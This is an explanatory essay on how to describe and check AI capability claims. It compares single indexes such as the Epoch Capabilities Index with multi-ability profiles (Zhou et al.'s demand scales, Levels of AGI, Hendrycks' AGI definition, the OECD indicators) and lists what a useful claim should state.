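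In early 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order bars the company from claiming that the service does so unless the company has evidence. It also requires DoNotPay to pay money and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

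A bar exam score alone would be poor evidence for such a claim. The FTC could also ask for evidence behind "PhD-level" in an advertisement, though AB 489 doesn't cover the term because a PhD isn't a licence. "PhD-level" is also harder to test than DoNotPay's claim. A lawyer's work includes known tasks, such as drafting a valid contract, that a tester can check. Altman said only that talking to GPT-5 felt like talking to an expert, which a regulator would struggle to disprove.

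## Describing ability by a profile instead of one label

Developers could make a claim like "PhD-level" easier to check by replacing it with a profile, which is a set of separate ratings for different abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and knowledge of law. Many public rankings instead combine a model's results into one number.

### What one number leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch can't simply average them, because models have taken different sets of tests and some tests are much harder than others. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

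expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the benchmark results, so a model gets a high value by doing well on benchmarks that other capable models do badly on.

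For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Between a model with an index value of 140 and one with 150, the expected score rises from about 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from about 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two.

Epoch also calculates values for single fields. Soon after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported values for Astra of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect of a model with an overall value of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 for software engineering, so a software company that chose between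 the two by overall value would have picked Astra, despite its lower value for software engineering.

The best overall value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap between Astra's two field scores equals about five months of progress. Leads of two or three points between models are less certain. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a value of 161.7, with a plausible range from 159.0 to 164.9.

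A value also needs a date, because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results come in. By 11 November 2026, Epoch's newsletter put Astra's overall value at 169, three points higher than in September.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models, not for people. Astra's scores therefore don't mean that it is closer to a professional mathematician than to a professional software engineer. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most people get nearly perfect scores on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so the post uses four numbers.

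A single overall score can also hide a decline in one skill. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rated Astra higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of long office assignments. Astra's analysis was better, but its presentation was worse. A firm that sends reports straight to clients might notice the worse presentation before the better analysis.

### Rating tasks by their demands

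A profile is most useful to an employer if it uses the same scales as a description of the work. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built 18 scales that can describe both an AI system's abilities and the demands of a task. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more.

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. These two matter because a task can become harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic.

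The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. In a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus ratings of five people, averaging 0.86 on a measure of agreement where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. In their 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and it answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate correctly. If the researchers added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

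Profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. The small model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the mathematics benchmark OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH's hard half. Their designers had presented all four as tests of reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, far above the level of 2 that a typical GSM8K question requires, while the hard OlymMATH questions require levels of 4 or 5 on several scales. GPQA requires less reasoning than easy OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. A low GPQA score may therefore come from weak reasoning or from missing facts, and a company could supply missing facts by giving the model a reference book, but that wouldn't fix weak reasoning.

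A simplified example with two scales shows how a profile can predict success. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 2.5 in legal knowledge, and that its chance of meeting each demand is:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (ability − demand)))

The slope of 2 is invented. If the model has to meet both demands, and its chances of meeting each are independent, its chance of meeting both is the two chances multiplied together.

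| Task | Demands (reasoning, law) | Chance on reasoning | Chance on law | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out repayments on a complicated loan | 4, 1 | 73% | 95% | 70% |
| Decide whether a tenant can end a lease early | 1, 4 | over 99% | 5% | 5% |

An employer who knew only the model's average ability of 3.5 and used it for both scales would predict a 27% chance of success on each task. That is much too low for the loan task and much too high for the lease task.

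Zhou and colleagues got their best predictions from a more flexible method. For each model, they trained a separate program to predict success from a question's demand ratings and how easy the answer is to guess. On questions like those in the training data, these programs distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used the question's text. The programs' probabilities were also considerably more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, the programs predicted substantially better than the best alternative.

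This is good evidence that demand ratings carry over from one test to another. But the unfamiliar tasks were also benchmark questions, and all 15 models came out before spring 2025. The study doesn't show whether the ratings would predict how an agent handles a week-long project, where it may have to discover the demands as it goes.

### Profiles that compare AI with people

Zhou and colleagues' scales describe tasks, so a model's rating doesn't depend on how any group of people performs. Other frameworks compare models with people, but they differ in which group they use.

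Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, sorts systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the levels as running from 0 (no AI) to 5 (a system that outperforms everyone). A level 4 or "Virtuoso" system performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue reached that level in one narrow field, but no general system had. The framework improved on a bare label like "expert" by specifying a comparison group and a percentile.

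Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose scoring a model on ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The abilities come from a long-established theory of human intelligence. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the proposal leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from that theory because it is about digital systems.

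The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers. The indicators cover nine abilities, including social interaction, creativity and handling objects. Experts rate AI on each ability from level 1, for problems solved long ago, to level 5, for AI that can do everything people can do with that ability.

| Framework | What it rates | Human reference |
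|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance in one field or in general | Skilled adults, by percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, averaged | A well-educated adult |
| OECD indicators | Nine abilities, on five levels | Everything people can do with each ability |

A model's rating can depend on the people it is compared with. Many university graduates speak only one language, so a model that translates contracts better than most of them may still be worse than most professional translators. A company that needs a translator should compare the model with skilled adults. The broad sample of adults in Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would be less suitable.

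Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten abilities into an "AGI Score", which brings back the problems of a single number. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an excellent score on one ability can make up for having none of another. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing long-term memories would score 90%, yet at work it would have to learn the whole project again every day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that missing memory was a real weakness of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Their definition also leaves out the ability to act independently, and doesn't specify whether a model may rely on a person to prompt it at each step.

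The OECD's indicators cover abilities that most benchmarks ignore, but they don't describe any one product. The OECD bases its ratings on the leading systems in each area, including language models, social agents and robots. The system that reaches level 3 in language may not be the one that reaches level 3 in handling objects, so an employer can't assume that a single system has the whole profile.

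### Whether profiles are worth the trouble

Most profiles still depend on benchmark questions, so they have the same gaps. Most questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection don't require understanding other people's minds or reasoning about space, so they provide little evidence about either ability. The OECD acknowledges that good tests for its higher levels often don't exist, so it has to rely more on its experts' judgement.

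Researchers also disagree about which abilities to include. Zhou and colleagues say in their preprint that working memory and processing speed are useful for describing people but not very informative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give these two abilities a fifth of their total. Two careful profiles of the same model could therefore look quite different. A single index only partly avoids this choice, because someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

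A profile is also harder to communicate than a label. A manager can remember that a model is "PhD-level" but not 18 decimals. To use the decimals, the manager also needs to know the demands of a job, and could get a language model to rate them, as Zhou and colleagues did. But an ability rating is the level of demand at which a model fails half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate. In the example above, a 95% chance of meeting a demand would require an ability about one and a half levels higher than the demand.

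The most serious weakness of profiles is that researchers have rarely compared them with results at work. The OECD has estimated which occupations AI could affect over the next five to ten years by matching its indicators to the occupations' requirements. This shows how closely AI's rated abilities match a job description, not how well any system has done the job. Personnel psychologists, by contrast, have for decades compared people's test scores with ratings of their work.

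Simple indexes are reasonable to use in the meantime, because benchmark scores are strongly correlated and one number contains much of the information in a profile. Differences between fields can also be small. In May 2026, for example, the mathematics values of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall values. Chance has less effect on an overall index, because it uses more results than a field index, for which Epoch requires only two benchmarks.

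A single scale is especially useful for tracking progress over several years, because old benchmarks become too easy and new models are tested on different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, uses such a scale to forecast progress and to look for sudden accelerations, which might be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. With 18 separate scales, it would be harder to tell whether overall progress had accelerated.

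Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. This is only weak evidence that the index tracks more than skill at exams, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same period will seem to move together.

The index can't show whether a model is good enough for a job, since even the top two models fell short of Epoch's standard in Hong's test. It is still a reasonable way to shortlist models, and a profile may help explain why one of them fails at a particular task.

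Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a compromise between a profile and a single label. The company calculates a separate index for each of several professions, such as law or healthcare, and weights each ability by how often tasks in that profession need it. This gives a hospital one number that is more relevant than a general index. But weighting by frequency can understate important abilities that are rarely needed. Recognising a stroke may be a small part of a clinic's work, so the index would hardly change if a model were bad at it.

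### What a capability claim should include

Nobody could test OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", because it doesn't identify the work or define success. The same announcement includes a much more useful comparison on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

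To be useful to an employer, a claim about a model's ability has to identify the tasks, who chose them, and how long they take people. It also has to describe the test conditions, because the same model can get very different scores under different conditions. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold but 99.9% with an adapter for its developer's system, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Both scores are real, but a customer can expect results close to the higher one only with a similar setup.

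The claim should specify who or what graded the work, since an automated judge can be much more lenient than people, as the one for the Remote Labor Index was. It should also include the model's reliability, meaning how often it succeeds, whether it succeeds again on the same task, and how bad its failures are. Finally, it should specify how the model was supervised, because a clinic that used the medical chatbot AMIE without a doctor watching couldn't rely on the results of the supervised study in Boston.

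When models have equal scores, cost can decide which one to use. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on one of its indexes and cost about 40% less per task. A claim about a model's ability also needs a date and the model's exact name, because models and tests change within months.

Suppose a company advertises Claude Fable 5 as an "expert-level freelancer". The results of the Remote Labor Index would support this claim instead:

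In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 attempted 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, many of them in design, video and audio. The freelancers had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project. The model worked in Claude Code without human help. It had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to review its work. Each project cost up to $150. Human graders judged 15.8% of the results to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The model submitted only one result per project, so its consistency on repeated attempts is unknown.

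A design studio could tell from this that it would have to check everything the model produced and redo most of it. The studio would also know from the date to look for newer results, which were much better by November.
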